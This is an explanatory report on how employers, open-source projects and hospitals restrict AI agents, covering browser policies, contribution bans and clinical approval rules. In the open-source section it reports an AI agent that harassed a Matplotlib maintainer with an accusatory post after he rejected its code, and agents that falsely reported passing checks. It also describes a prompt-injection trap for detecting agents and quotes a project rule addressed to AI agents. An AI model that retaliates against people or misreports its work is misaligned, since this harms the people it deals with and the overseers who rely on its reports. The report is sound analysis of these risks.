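No survey appears to have counted the employers that block AI browsers, and there is no well-documented case of a named employer doing so on Gartner's advice. The best evidence of refusals is secondhand and predates the note. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that sells protection for AI agents, told Hurley in November 2025 that he had seen organizations refuse AI browsers or lean toward refusing them. The one employer Hurley names as having a policy, Nero Consulting, encouraged employees to use Atlas. Its chief executive,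 Anthony Oren, blocked particular applications only when security made it absolutely necessary, and he expected the company to fall behind if it did without AI.

After the note came out, administrators could easily find instructions for acting on it. By December 19, CIAOPS (2025), a blog on Microsoft's business software, had published a step-by-step guide to detecting and blocking Comet and similar browsers. The guide is evidence that someone expected demand for such instructions, but not of how many readers used them. *Gartner* (2025), a notice on the University of Hong Kong's website, passes on the warning without announcing a ban.

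The available figures measure use of AI browsers rather than bans on them. The cybersecurity firm Cyberhaven reported in October 2025, within days of Atlas's launch, that 27.7 percent of organizations had at least one user who had installed it. The share was 67 percent in the technology industry and 40 percent in finance, according to Briefly's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner*, a digest of a Computerworld article. Because one user is enough for an organization to be counted, some of those counted may have banned the browser later or had a ban that an employee ignored.

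A survey of 400 IT and security professionals in North America, which Google Cloud commissioned from the research firm Omdia, found that 92 percent of organizations let employees use public generative AI applications. The published figure doesn't cover agents in browsers, so an employer could be among the 92 percent and still block Comet.

### The same agent in Chrome and Edge

An employer can keep out Comet or Atlas by preventing staff from installing it, but Chrome is already on their computers and their work may depend on it. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser*, which promotes a competing product, says of Gartner's advice that blocking a new browser may be straightforward but restricting Chrome is much harder. Thurrott observed that Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows, arguably met Gartner's definition when the note appeared. Xu nevertheless suggested that organizations that already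 trusted Microsoft with their data would find Edge attractive if it gained more agentic functions.

Google added its assistant, Gemini, to Chrome through ordinary updates. Version 143 began bringing it to most US users of Workspace, Google's office software, who had access to the Gemini app. Version 144 added the agent, called auto browse, for some users outside businesses. In March 2026, Google began rolling out the assistant across all Workspace plans, on by default unless an administrator had already disabled it (Google, 2026). An employer that blocked Comet in December and did nothing further could therefore have had a similar sidebar in its standard browser by spring.

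On April 22, Google announced that eligible Workspace users in the United States could use its auto browse agent if their organization turned it on by policy (Still and Berschadski, 2026, *New ways to navigate the AI era with Google's enterprise platforms*). The agent pauses before steps such as making a purchase or sending an email, and either asks for confirmation or leaves the step to the user. By August, Google was also bringing it to Android phones in the US (Payne, 2026, *Gemini in Chrome for Android is rolling out to everyone*). Microsoft was similarly cautious with business customers, introducing agentic browsing in May as a limited preview that administrators enable by policy (Microsoft, 2026, *New in Edge for Business*).

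Both companies provide settings that turn off the agent and leave the assistant running.

| Browser | Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | GeminiSettings | The whole assistant |
| Chrome | GeminiActOnWebSettings | The agent only |
| Chrome | GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs and GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs | The sites on which the agent may or may not act |
| Edge | AllowBrowsingWithCopilot | The agent only |

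The Chrome settings come from *Gemini in Chrome*, a Google help page for administrators. The page also lists auto browse as unavailable to managed users. This conflicts with the April announcement and may be out of date.

In Edge, an administrator who disables the policy turns the agent off and stops users from turning it on. If the policy is left unset, the agent is off by default but any user can turn it on, according to Microsoft's documentation. An employer that never sets the policy is therefore leaving the choice to each employee rather than abstaining, much as employers did with OpenClaw before they banned it.

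The enterprise version of Atlas also let administrators disable agent mode as early as November 2025, though it lacked some other security controls. Gartner's advice to block such browsers entirely therefore went further than withholding the ability to act. An employer that turns off only the agent prevents it from making mistaken purchases or completing employees' training courses in that browser, but the sidebar can still send confidential pages to the vendor.

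These switches exist only because the vendors chose to provide them. In April 2026, Google added "skills" to Chrome, which let users save a prompt and run it again with one click, and turned them on for everyone with access to the assistant. Google's *Turn your AI prompts into one-click tools using skills in Chrome* (2026) told administrators that skills had no separate control. An employer that objected to them would have to give up the assistant. A saved prompt is much less consequential than an agent, but a vendor could release a more consequential feature the same way. Microsoft has been removing Edge's separate Copilot Mode and making AI more central to the browser, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Tests New Agentic AI Controls in Edge for Business*.

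### Whether a block is futile

Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* argues that Gartner was wrong to single out browsers. Employees already paste confidential documents into chatbots, and prompt injection threatens every agent, in a browser or not. Microsoft 365, Slack, Zoom and Salesforce all contain AI features that staff use daily. "You can ban Comet and Atlas, but you cannot ban Microsoft," the article concludes, and it recommends tools that monitor agents wherever they run. Javvad Malik of the training company KnowBe4 objected more mildly that blanket bans "are rarely sustainable long-term strategies", and preferred to assess each AI service separately.

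The settings in Chrome and Edge partly address this. An employer that needs Microsoft's software can still turn off the agent in Edge. It would need to check every other product for an equivalent setting, and some may not have one, but that doesn't justify allowing Comet as well.

Pasting a document into a chatbot is also an imperfect comparison, because the employee chooses that document. A sidebar can pick up whatever is open in other tabs, such as a customer's records, without the employee thinking about it.

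Pawel Kurzelewski, head of security at Opera, which makes its own AI browser, told Hurley that these browsers need no special treatment because a security measure that stops a human user will also stop an agent. That is true of a site the employee cannot open. But if a clerk is allowed to issue refunds, a hidden instruction could make the clerk's agent issue one without bypassing any security measure. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser protection, wanted limits on the agent itself, including on the sites it can reach. With Chrome's site lists, an employer could let the agent search for flights but keep it out of the payroll system.

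The critics have a stronger argument when they say employees can get around a block. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security expected people to try AI browsers at home and bring the habit to work through personal devices and synchronized accounts, which a block on company laptops does not prevent. Rebholz proposed allowing access to email, Slack and other sensitive systems only from approved devices, which protects the accounts even if an employee installs Comet at home.

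In December 2025 employers also gave up little by waiting. Bloomberg's *AI Browsers Aren’t Smart Enough Yet to Take Over the Internet* (2025) reported after a month of testing that the new browsers still had occasional bugs and failed at some seemingly simple requests. That finding is now a year old. As the agents improve, employers give up more by blocking them, and those that did so because the agents were unreliable have less reason to continue.

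Gartner has since moved partly toward its critics' position. In May 2026 it warned against treating agents as "either locked down or fully trusted" and urged companies to distinguish an agent's ability to act from the scope of its access (Gartner, 2026). It also predicted that 40 percent of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps discovered only after something went wrong. Such withdrawals would not count as abstentions, because the enterprises would already have given the agents the ability to act.

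### Vivaldi's refusal to build the features

The browser maker Vivaldi, a small Norwegian company that uses the same open-source code as Chrome, decided in August 2025 not to build AI features of this kind. Its chief executive, Jon von Tetzchner, announced that Vivaldi would not use a language model to add a chatbot, a summarizer or a tool that suggests form entries until more rigorous ways of doing those things existed.

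Von Tetzchner mainly objected that an assistant that reads pages for people turns them from explorers into spectators. He also argued that summaries keep readers away from the original sites and that language models add to misinformation. These reasons have little to do with the danger of letting software act. Vivaldi ruled out the sidebar as well as early agent features, and his main objection would apply even to an agent that never made mistakes, because it would still do the user's browsing for them.

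Vivaldi's decision is a clearer abstention than anything on record from the employers. The company could have bought access to a model as its competitors did, and it published its refusal and the reasons. It also had something to gain, since a small browser needs a way to stand out and some users dislike AI features. Larger competitors went ahead anyway, with OpenAI launching Atlas about eight weeks later and Google putting an agent into Chrome. It is unclear whether Vivaldi still holds its position in late 2026, and its promise left room to change course if the technology improved.

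## Open-source projects that refuse contributions from autonomous agents

Employers that block OpenClaw or an AI browser set rules for their own staff. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, copy and offer to change, also have to deal with agents that strangers run. Many projects let people write code with AI, but some of them refuse anything an agent submits by itself.

### How a stranger's code reaches a project

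On GitHub, anyone with an account can normally propose a change to a public project. At NetBox, a program for documenting computer networks, the process begins when a user opens an issue, a public bug report or feature request. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, assigns the issue to a volunteer, who changes a copy of the code and submits a pull request, which asks the project to adopt the change. A maintainer reviews the pull request and merges it into the official code or rejects it.

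A pull request is like the draft in the refund example. The official code does not change until a maintainer merges the pull request, so an agent cannot break the software just by opening one. But somebody, often a volunteer, has to read what the agent sends.

*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) treats review as an investment with an uncertain return. Writing a plausible change used to take effort, so a submission was some evidence that the contributor cared about the project. Even a weak first attempt could be worth a maintainer's time, because the newcomer might improve and eventually help run the project. An agent can produce the code, the description and the replies to a reviewer's questions with almost no human effort, but reviewing them takes as long as before. The maintainers of the Zig programming language ban all AI contributions, arguing in part that time spent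 reviewing AI output does nothing to bring in trustworthy contributors.

GitHub lets every account open pull requests unless a project disables or restricts them. A project that wants contributions from human strangers but not from their agents therefore has to write a rule and find a way to enforce it.

### How many projects have such rules

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) covers the AI policies of 281 projects and organizations. Of these, 245 came from the 2,000 most-starred GitHub projects that had at least 100 recorded changes, were not copies of other projects and had been active in 2026. About 12 percent of those 2,000 projects had an AI policy. The researchers found the policies by searching each project's contributor guide, any dedicated AI policy and any instruction file for coding agents, then discarding false matches by hand. They added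 the policies of 36 well-known projects and organizations, such as the Linux kernel.

Of these policies, 83.3 percent permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9 percent forbid it. Twenty-six, or about 9 percent, explicitly bar autonomous agents. (The study's figure of 13.8 percent is a share of the 188 countermeasures it counted against low-quality AI contributions.) The share that effectively bars agents is higher, because a ban on all AI-written code also covers code from agents. A high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the change, is required by 189 policies, and only three allow full automation. Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden". This conclusion applies to projects with a policy, but most popular projects have none.

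Requests, a Python library for fetching data from the web, permits AI-written code if the contributor takes responsibility for every line, but its policy says "Absolutely no unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw". DSPy, a Stanford project for building software on language models, closes agents' contributions without review and may permanently ban the account. Its policy says, "If you are an AI agent reading this: do not open PRs," and instructs the agent to tell its user to submit the work instead. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own computer, ask autonomous agents to remove the project from their list of targets. DSPy and llama.cpp are AI projects, so their rules probably don't stem from a general dislike of AI.

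Scientific Python publishes template policies that projects can adopt instead of writing their own, including one with the sentence "Autonomous agents may not contribute." The *AI contribution policy* of the web framework Hanami has a section headed "Agents not allowed", aimed at agents that act without a person's approval.

Unlike Hora and colleagues, Robles and German counted the reasons for these rules, in 42 projects that ban AI contributions altogether. The 42 come from a collection of 209 projects that partly overlaps with the one Hora and colleagues studied. Robles and German chose the 209 for variety rather than representativeness.

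| Reason for prohibiting AI contributions | Projects, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 34 |
| Quality and correctness of the code | 33 |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 |
| Contributors cannot certify their right to submit the code | 15 |
| Trust and culture in the community | 15 |
| Contributors' learning | 14 |
| Labor, consent and the environment | 8 |
| Security | 3 |

Companies that banned OpenClaw mostly cited security. Among open-source projects' reasons, security comes last, presumably because opening a pull request doesn't give an agent access to the project's accounts. The copyright objection applies equally to a person who pastes in AI output. The burden on maintainers and the lack of learning by contributors are better reasons for singling out agents, since an agent can submit changes all night and there may be no person behind it to learn anything.

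### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent retaliated against Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, after he turned down its code. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. In his first post about the episode, excerpted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh described a surge of low-quality contributions from coding agents. Matplotlib had responded by requiring a human in the loop who could show that they understood any new code.

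An AI agent using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request that replaced one function with a faster equivalent. The agent reported in *Two Hours of War* (2026), a log on its website, that the operation took 36 percent less time. Shambaugh closed the request, commenting that the issue was for human contributors. The agent then looked up his past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of gatekeeping. According to Willison (2026), it replied to the closed request with a link to the post.

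Shambaugh explained his decision in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The issue was labeled "good first issue", which marks easy tasks for newcomers. He had found the possible improvement himself, and had spent longer describing and measuring it than the change itself would have taken. He did this so that a beginner could learn by doing something useful, and he considered that effort wasted on an agent. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and dependent on the machine, so they would not have merged the code anyway. One reader objected that a human beginner would then have wasted time as well. Another answered that the beginner would at least have learned from the feedback.

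It is uncertain how far the agent acted on its own. GitHub's records showed the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. The pattern suggests that software was running the account, but someone could have instructed the agent earlier to hit back at critics.

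The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The operator apologized and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before it appeared. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was more skeptical about such agents in general, noting that people had posted much of the supposed AI activity on Moltbook.

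Shambaugh thought that whether a person had ordered the attack mattered less than many people assumed. If someone had, one operator with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people and remain untraceable. If nobody had, software had attacked someone for standing in its way. The refusal caused him more trouble than the time it took to close a request. He estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica then published, and later withdrew, an article containing AI-invented quotations attributed to him. Wikipedia's volunteers have had a similar experience. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that wrote several blog posts complaining about the editors who had banned it.

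Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* lists agents "directly interacting with the project" as an unacceptable use of AI, whether they open issues, submit pull requests or post comments. Contributors may use AI to understand the existing code, get ideas for a solution or translate their comments, but not to solve problems they couldn't solve themselves. This is stricter than most policies, because it also excludes careful people who rely on AI for skills they lack.

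### How a project can tell an agent from a person

Crabby-rathbun was easy to recognize as an agent because its profile displayed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a common joke among OpenClaw users. Other agents add a line naming the AI tool to the record of each change. The Requests project tells contributors to delete such lines so that a person takes full ownership of the code, but this also removes a clue that reviewers could use to identify agents.

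Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026) describes how the maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of tools that AI systems can connect to, used a prompt injection to identify pull requests from automated agents. After new pull requests rose from a handful a day to 20, 50 or more, the maintainer added a note to the contributor guide that promised agents faster treatment if they put three robot emoji in the title. Within 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests carried the emoji. The maintainer judged that another eight came from agents that had not followed the note, which would put the share from agents at around 70 percent.

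That share is probably far above the norm, because a list of AI tools is an obvious target for people who run agents. The trap also catches only agents that read and obey the guide, and an operator who knows the trick can tell an agent to ignore it. Some agents were much harder to spot by their behavior. They answered reviewers' comments, and at least one signed up for an outside service and configured a software build there, as the project required. Others reported that checks had passed when they hadn't.

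AutoGPT, an open-source project for building agents, accepts agents' pull requests but requires a signature to make sure a person is involved. Contributors must log in through GitHub and sign a license agreement in a browser, and AutoGPT closes the request if nobody signs within a week. Andrea Griffiths writes in GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, based on an interview in May, that agents are bad at this step and that most maintainers do not want an agent logged in to GitHub with broad access. Agents that work in a browser where the user is already logged in could make this check much weaker.

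Some projects have rules that don't depend on proof that software wrote the code. The Requests project bans accounts for bot-like behavior, such as mass pull requests, "whether they belong to a human or not". The testing tool Vitest labels suspicious submissions "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a real person responds, although an agent that can imitate a person's reply could still get past this rule.

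The team behind Ubuntu's server documentation abandoned the idea of banning AI. According to Ubuntu's account of the policy, a strict rule would be "impossible to enforce" and would exclude people who need AI to participate. The team instead wrote a file listing requests that agents should refuse, such as a user's request to "polish" pages that nobody wanted changed. A separate filter closes blank or nonsensical reports, though it occasionally closes a maintainer's report too. Spam has fallen since the team began adding these measures in March 2026. The team has received no unwanted polishing since it added the instruction, but the author could not tell whether the instruction was responsible or the team had been lucky.

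Maintainers can easily mistake a beginner for an agent, because both send clumsy changes from new accounts. That mistake may drive away a future colleague. If they take an agent for a beginner, they may write patient advice that nobody will ever use, which Glama's maintainer found "incredibly demotivating".

A project can avoid both mistakes by refusing pull requests from all outsiders. PocketBase, which makes a database program, temporarily limited pull requests to existing collaborators because of what it called LLM spam. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports that tldraw and Flue close outside pull requests automatically, with Flue directing proposals to its issues or discussions instead, and that the browser project Ladybird accepts pull requests only from maintainers. AI may not have been the only reason for Ladybird's rule. Such a policy is easy to enforce, but it also stops human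 newcomers from contributing in the usual way because of what other people's agents did.

### Projects that changed their minds

NetBox used to reject contributions that were entirely AI-generated and required a human to submit every pull request. Hora and colleagues found that the project had since removed the ban and added guidance for coding agents. They expect more projects to move from bans toward instructions as the tools improve.

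NetBox already had other protections for its reviewers before the change. Contributors had to wait for a maintainer to assign them an issue, and community members could have at most three pull requests open at once. Such limits make a flood of unsolicited code less of a threat. NetBox is also unusual because its core maintainers work for a company, NetBox Labs, that now offers its own agents. The company may have found a ban awkward, but neither the study nor NetBox Labs' *NetBox Agents Public Preview* links the reversal to the company's agents. Those agents ask for human approval by default, so the reversal does not amount to an endorsement of unsupervised agents.

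Other clear reversals are hard to find. Debian's developers voted to allow AI-assisted work and rejected proposals for a ban, according to AInauten's *Debian won't ban AI code from its Linux distribution*, but Debian had no ban to reverse. GCC, a widely used compiler, instead adopted a policy against most AI-written code, with exceptions for small, clearly marked contributions and some test cases, as Rudra reports in *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly*.

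Hora and colleagues also followed 92 dedicated AI policy files, 84 of them created in 2026, and found that maintainers had already revised about half. Among the 31 revisions with a clear explanation, eight strengthened quality controls and three restricted AI use further, including one that forbade agents from interacting with the project. In an earlier study of 118 policies, 78 percent were permissive, compared with 83.3 percent in the new study. The new sample was larger and included more kinds of file, so the rise may reflect which projects the researchers included rather than projects relaxing their rules.

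### Why competition is weaker here

A company that refuses to use agents may lose sales to a faster rival, but most open-source projects charge nothing for their software, and their volunteers do not lose their livelihoods if another project adds features sooner. Accepting every agent's pull request would not necessarily make a project faster either, because maintainers are already short of time to review code. They must also maintain whatever they merge long afterward.

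Maintainers who refuse agents from outsiders can still use AI themselves. Robles and German found five projects, including the terminal program Ghostty and the data library Polars, that exempt trusted maintainers from the AI rules outsiders must follow. Such a project gives up much less than an employer that bars all its staff from using agents, so its refusal is easier to sustain.

Projects that ban agents still face some pressure to accept their contributions. Nicholas Tindle, AutoGPT's founding AI engineer, welcomes them as "somebody else paying for your compute". AutoGPT's checks require agents to test their changes, and Tindle now rarely sees a pull request that does not work, though many do not fit the project's plans. If other projects can get similar results, a ban will mean turning down useful free labor.

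Anyone who dislikes a project's policy can also copy the code and start a competing version, called a fork. This can happen to projects that allow AI-generated code as well as those that refuse it. IT Services Circle's *Should Veteran Open‑Source Projects Embrace AI‑Generated Code?* reports that Drew DeVault, a longtime contributor to the text editor Vim, objected to AI-generated code there and started Vim Classic, which forbids it. But a fork needs its own maintainers, so switching to one is harder than changing suppliers.

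The supply of contributors may matter more in the long run. Hora and colleagues cite estimates that close to 30 percent of GitHub projects, and 76 percent of new ones, used coding agents in early 2026. As agent use spreads, a project that bans all AI assistance will have fewer programmers to recruit from. A rule like the one at Requests still admits programmers who use agents if they supervise the work and take responsibility for the result.

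## Hospitals that let AI recommend but not order or treat

At UCHealth, a health system based in Aurora, Colorado, a medical order prepared by AI has no effect until someone with the authority accepts it, much like a pull request at an open-source project. Several other American health systems have similar rules for clinical work, though they let AI agents phone patients or close help-desk tickets. Mistakes are more serious for hospitals than for a project like Matplotlib, but hospitals also have less choice about what AI may do, because the law restricts it.

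### Levels of clinical autonomy

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) is a US nonprofit that evaluates health technology. In a February 2026 report, it distinguished four levels of AI autonomy, using blood pressure medication as its example.

| Level | What the AI does | What the clinician does | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Displays blood pressure trends | Reviews the data and decides on any change in medication | Most existing tools are at level 1 or 2 |
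| 2. Semi-autonomous | Recommends a change in medication or flags a worrying reading | Must approve | As above |
| 3. Supervised autonomy | Tells patients to change their dose, using an approved algorithm | Intervenes only if a safety threshold is crossed | Limited, with some pilots |
| 4. Full autonomy | Starts and adjusts prescriptions | Nothing | Hypothetical |

PHTI's level numbers don't match those in the refund example. An AI system that waits for approval is at PHTI's level 2, while level 3 has a human on the loop. The health systems described below allow level 2 but not level 3.

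Randomized trials of tools at the first two levels found that clinicians followed treatment guidelines more closely and patients' blood pressure fell modestly. PHTI argues that AI can reach its full value only at levels 3 and 4. Only one in four American patients with high blood pressure has it under control. Participants at the workshop behind the report wanted to compare AI with the care people actually get, which for some is none. On this view, a hospital that requires a clinician at every step also takes a risk, because patients go untreated when no clinician has time for them.

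### What UCHealth and CommonSpirit allow

Richard Zane, UCHealth's chief medical and innovation officer, said in Becker's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026) that the health system's AI "does not independently diagnose, order, or treat". It can strongly recommend a treatment and fill in the order, but a clinician must click "accept". UCHealth's agents also have no access to ordering, so an agent that misread a record or followed a prompt injection could put a bad suggestion in front of a doctor but couldn't place the order.

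Humans at UCHealth sign every clinical order and note "for now", Zane said. The health system is deploying agents for administrative documentation, scheduling, patient flow, billing and payment. It keeps full logs of what they do and can shut them off immediately. An agent starts in what Zane called a "shadow-like mode" and is given autonomy once it has proved accurate. Zane did not name any agents that have reached that stage.

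CommonSpirit, which has 150 hospitals, appears to have made a more lasting commitment. According to *Avoiding Missteps*, an American Hospital Association report on a July 2026 conference, a clinician will always stand between any AI tool and any patient when the tool could otherwise diagnose or act on its own. The word "always" is the association's paraphrase. CommonSpirit's chief information officer, Daniel Barchi, was quoted as saying, "There is no special rule that AI gets to play by." That principle could eventually weaken the case for the restriction, because an AI system that passed the same tests as a doctor would have some claim to the same authority.

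CommonSpirit has adopted AI widely, with 260 tools in place, though a 25-member committee has rejected 17 proposed uses. The association gives no reasons for those rejections, so they may have had little to do with autonomy. It describes only one refusal, in which CommonSpirit dropped the vendor of an AI note-taking tool over the use of patients' data. Barchi highlighted two tools that find people for staff to help: one identifies candidates for cancer screening, and the other looks for signs of human trafficking among emergency patients in Arizona. CommonSpirit's rule would permit an agent to schedule appointments or file insurance claims, but it is unclear which tasks, if any, its AI completes alone.

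Other health systems let AI talk to patients. WellSpan Health, which has nine hospitals, uses an agent called ANNA that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month with no clinician on the line. ANNA is limited to safety monitoring and outreach about missed care. According to AHA, a person reviews every interaction before WellSpan gives the agent more autonomy. At Mount Sinai in New York, an agent called Sofiya phones patients before a heart procedure to give instructions and answer questions. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that the head of the unit credits Sofiya with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months. But a Mount Sinai nurse testified that nurses still have to check its work, so the saving is smaller if the 200 hours leave out that checking.

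Yale New Haven Health requires a human in the loop for every tool that supports a diagnosis or clinical decision, but it lets administrative agents that exceed their benchmarks run by themselves with periodic audits. Hoag, a two-hospital network in California, has deployed no agents. Its chief digital officer, Kathy Azeez-Narain, told Becker's that the necessary oversight doesn't broadly exist yet. Hoag is preparing audit trails and legal frameworks so that it can adopt agents later.

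### A survey with very few respondents, perhaps

A handful of executives cannot show how common such rules are. The most quotable figures come from Carta Healthcare's *Healthcare Leaders Reject Autonomous AI, Favor Hybrid Intelligence for Accuracy and Trust* (2025), a press release about a November 2025 survey by the research firm Reaction Data. Misinterpretation of data was the top risk of AI without human oversight for 62.5 percent of respondents. Only 12.5 percent said autonomous AI had delivered the most value in their work so far, while 75 percent relied on human validation of AI output.

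Neither the release nor Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, which called the survey national, gives a sample size. All three figures, and the other two in the release (75 and 50 percent), are multiples of one eighth. Eight respondents could produce exactly these numbers, as could 16 or 24, but the more people answered, the less likely it is that every result would be a multiple of one eighth. With 80 respondents, for instance, only nine of the 81 possible counts would give one.

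Carta sells a service that combines AI with expert clinicians who check the results, so it profits if hospitals distrust AI working alone. The headline also claims more than the survey answers support. A hospital can rely on human validation today without having rejected autonomous AI, and autonomous AI cannot have delivered the most value at a hospital that never installed it. In a similar survey released in August 2026, *81% of Health System IT Leaders Say Clinicians Must Stay in Control*, Carta reports that 77 percent of respondents had seen better outcomes when AI worked alongside clinicians than when it worked alone.

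Qventus, which sells automation to hospitals and so has the opposite interest, got a different picture when it surveyed and interviewed more than 60 technology executives at medium and large health systems for *Beyond the pilot* (2026). About 57 percent described their position on agents as healthy skepticism, and 34 percent were actively investing in them. Fewer than 6 percent had agents in use with a measurable return. Yet 55 percent said at least some of their AI projects already ran with limited oversight from staff. Neither company published a figure for deliberate refusals, so neither survey shows how common abstention is.

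### How much is choice and how much is law

Zane told Becker's that UCHealth limits its AI because of regulation, liability and culture, not because the models lack ability. Hospitals that keep a clinician in charge usually give several such reasons, and only some of them leave the hospital a choice.

Most state laws on medicine and pharmacy assume that a licensed human issues each prescription, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a note by the law firm Quarles. A hospital that stops its AI from prescribing in a state without an exemption is therefore mostly obeying the law, so its rule does not count as an abstention.

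In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting them. A hospital that bars AI from making any diagnosis independently is therefore stricter than federal law in at least one area. Sending messages to patients seldom requires a medical license, so hospitals that don't let agents do this are also making a choice.

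Liability leaves hospitals more discretion, because a hospital that is unsure who would pay for an error can still decide to take the risk. Lee Schwamm, Yale New Haven's chief digital health officer, thinks agents that deliver care to patients are the greatest opportunity to improve health, but he named immature liability frameworks and the risk of harm from unanticipated actions as major barriers. The approval click helps with liability even if it catches few mistakes, because it puts a clinician's name on the decision. "The physician owns that outcome," said Azeez-Narain, who attributed Hoag's limit to respect for what it means to be accountable to a patient, as well as to regulation.

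The safety argument often concerns information the AI doesn't have. Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models mostly analyze electronic records, which leave out how a patient walks or answers questions. Models can also misread the records. At Intermountain Health in Utah, a summarizing tool turned a nurse's note about housekeeping preparing a room into a report that the care team had "cleaned the patient". A nurse who knew the ward would notice that error at once, but might miss a subtler one, such as a wrong date for a lab test.

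Hospitals also lack evidence that particular tools work. Many adopted a sepsis-prediction model from Epic, the medical records company, and later evaluations found the model substantially less accurate than advertised. Epic says its model improved outcomes in clinical studies and that a newer version performs better. Experiences like this justify testing a tool before trusting it, but not refusing one that passes.

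Nurses' unions put pressure on hospitals from inside. Wicklund (2025) reports in *AI Can Diagnose, Prescribe, and Decide. Is it Time to Replace Clinicians?* that some health systems were slowing their AI plans to avoid alarming the unions. He names none of them, and a hospital is unlikely to announce that reason. In November 2025, members of the New York State Nurses Association told the City Council that private hospital systems were pouring money into AI while their units were short of staff. Nurses told Scientific American that they were not against technology, and many welcomed carefully validated tools. At UC Davis Health, a union representative used a right in the nurses' contract to request a formal discussion before a wearable monitor arrived. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage. The device could only give alerts, so dropping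 it was not a decision to stop AI from acting.

UCHealth therefore limits ordering by AI partly to comply with the law. CommonSpirit's commitment is more plausibly voluntary because, taken literally, it would still apply if the law changed. Nobody can test that until the states where CommonSpirit operates let AI treat patients.

### Whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

A rule that a clinician must click "accept" protects patients only if the clinician rejects bad suggestions. Psychologists call the tendency to go along with a machine's advice automation bias, and several experiments have measured it in doctors by planting errors in the advice.

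*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the suggestions contained no errors. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9 percent on average and the second 73.3 percent. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the average loss was about 23 percentage points per case.

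Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80 percent and 20 percent.

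Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) found a smaller effect in a larger study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Suggestions from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and suggestions from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model did little to help them notice the bias.

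All three studies measured diagnoses in artificial conditions, with no patient at risk, and the researchers planted errors far more often than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. Rarer errors might do less damage in total, but clinicians who have seen hundreds of good suggestions may also check the next one less carefully. None tested a screen like UCHealth's, which shows a finished order and an "accept" button. The closest parallel is Anthropic's test, in which most software developers approved a plainly dangerous command. Doctors in the three studies did better and rejected many wrong suggestions, but the approval step still lets a substantial share of errors through.

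In a real hospital, staff can also defer to an AI because a superior tells them to. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in an emergency department when an AI alert flagged possible sepsis in an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse followed protocol and told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a different drug.

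The AI in this case could only raise an alert, so the hospital was already using it in an advisory role. A person turned the alert into an order without checking whether it suited the patient, and a second person had to disobey it. One incident, told by the nurse who was proved right, can't show how often this happens. But it illustrates why a hospital that wants its clinicians to catch errors must also let them disagree with the AI without getting into trouble.

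### Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a trial of an AI system meant to eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Its developer, Doctronic, is a telehealth company that also sells video visits with doctors. According to the abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026), the state won't enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company complies with a contract.

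The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), runs for 12 months and sets out how a renewal works:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
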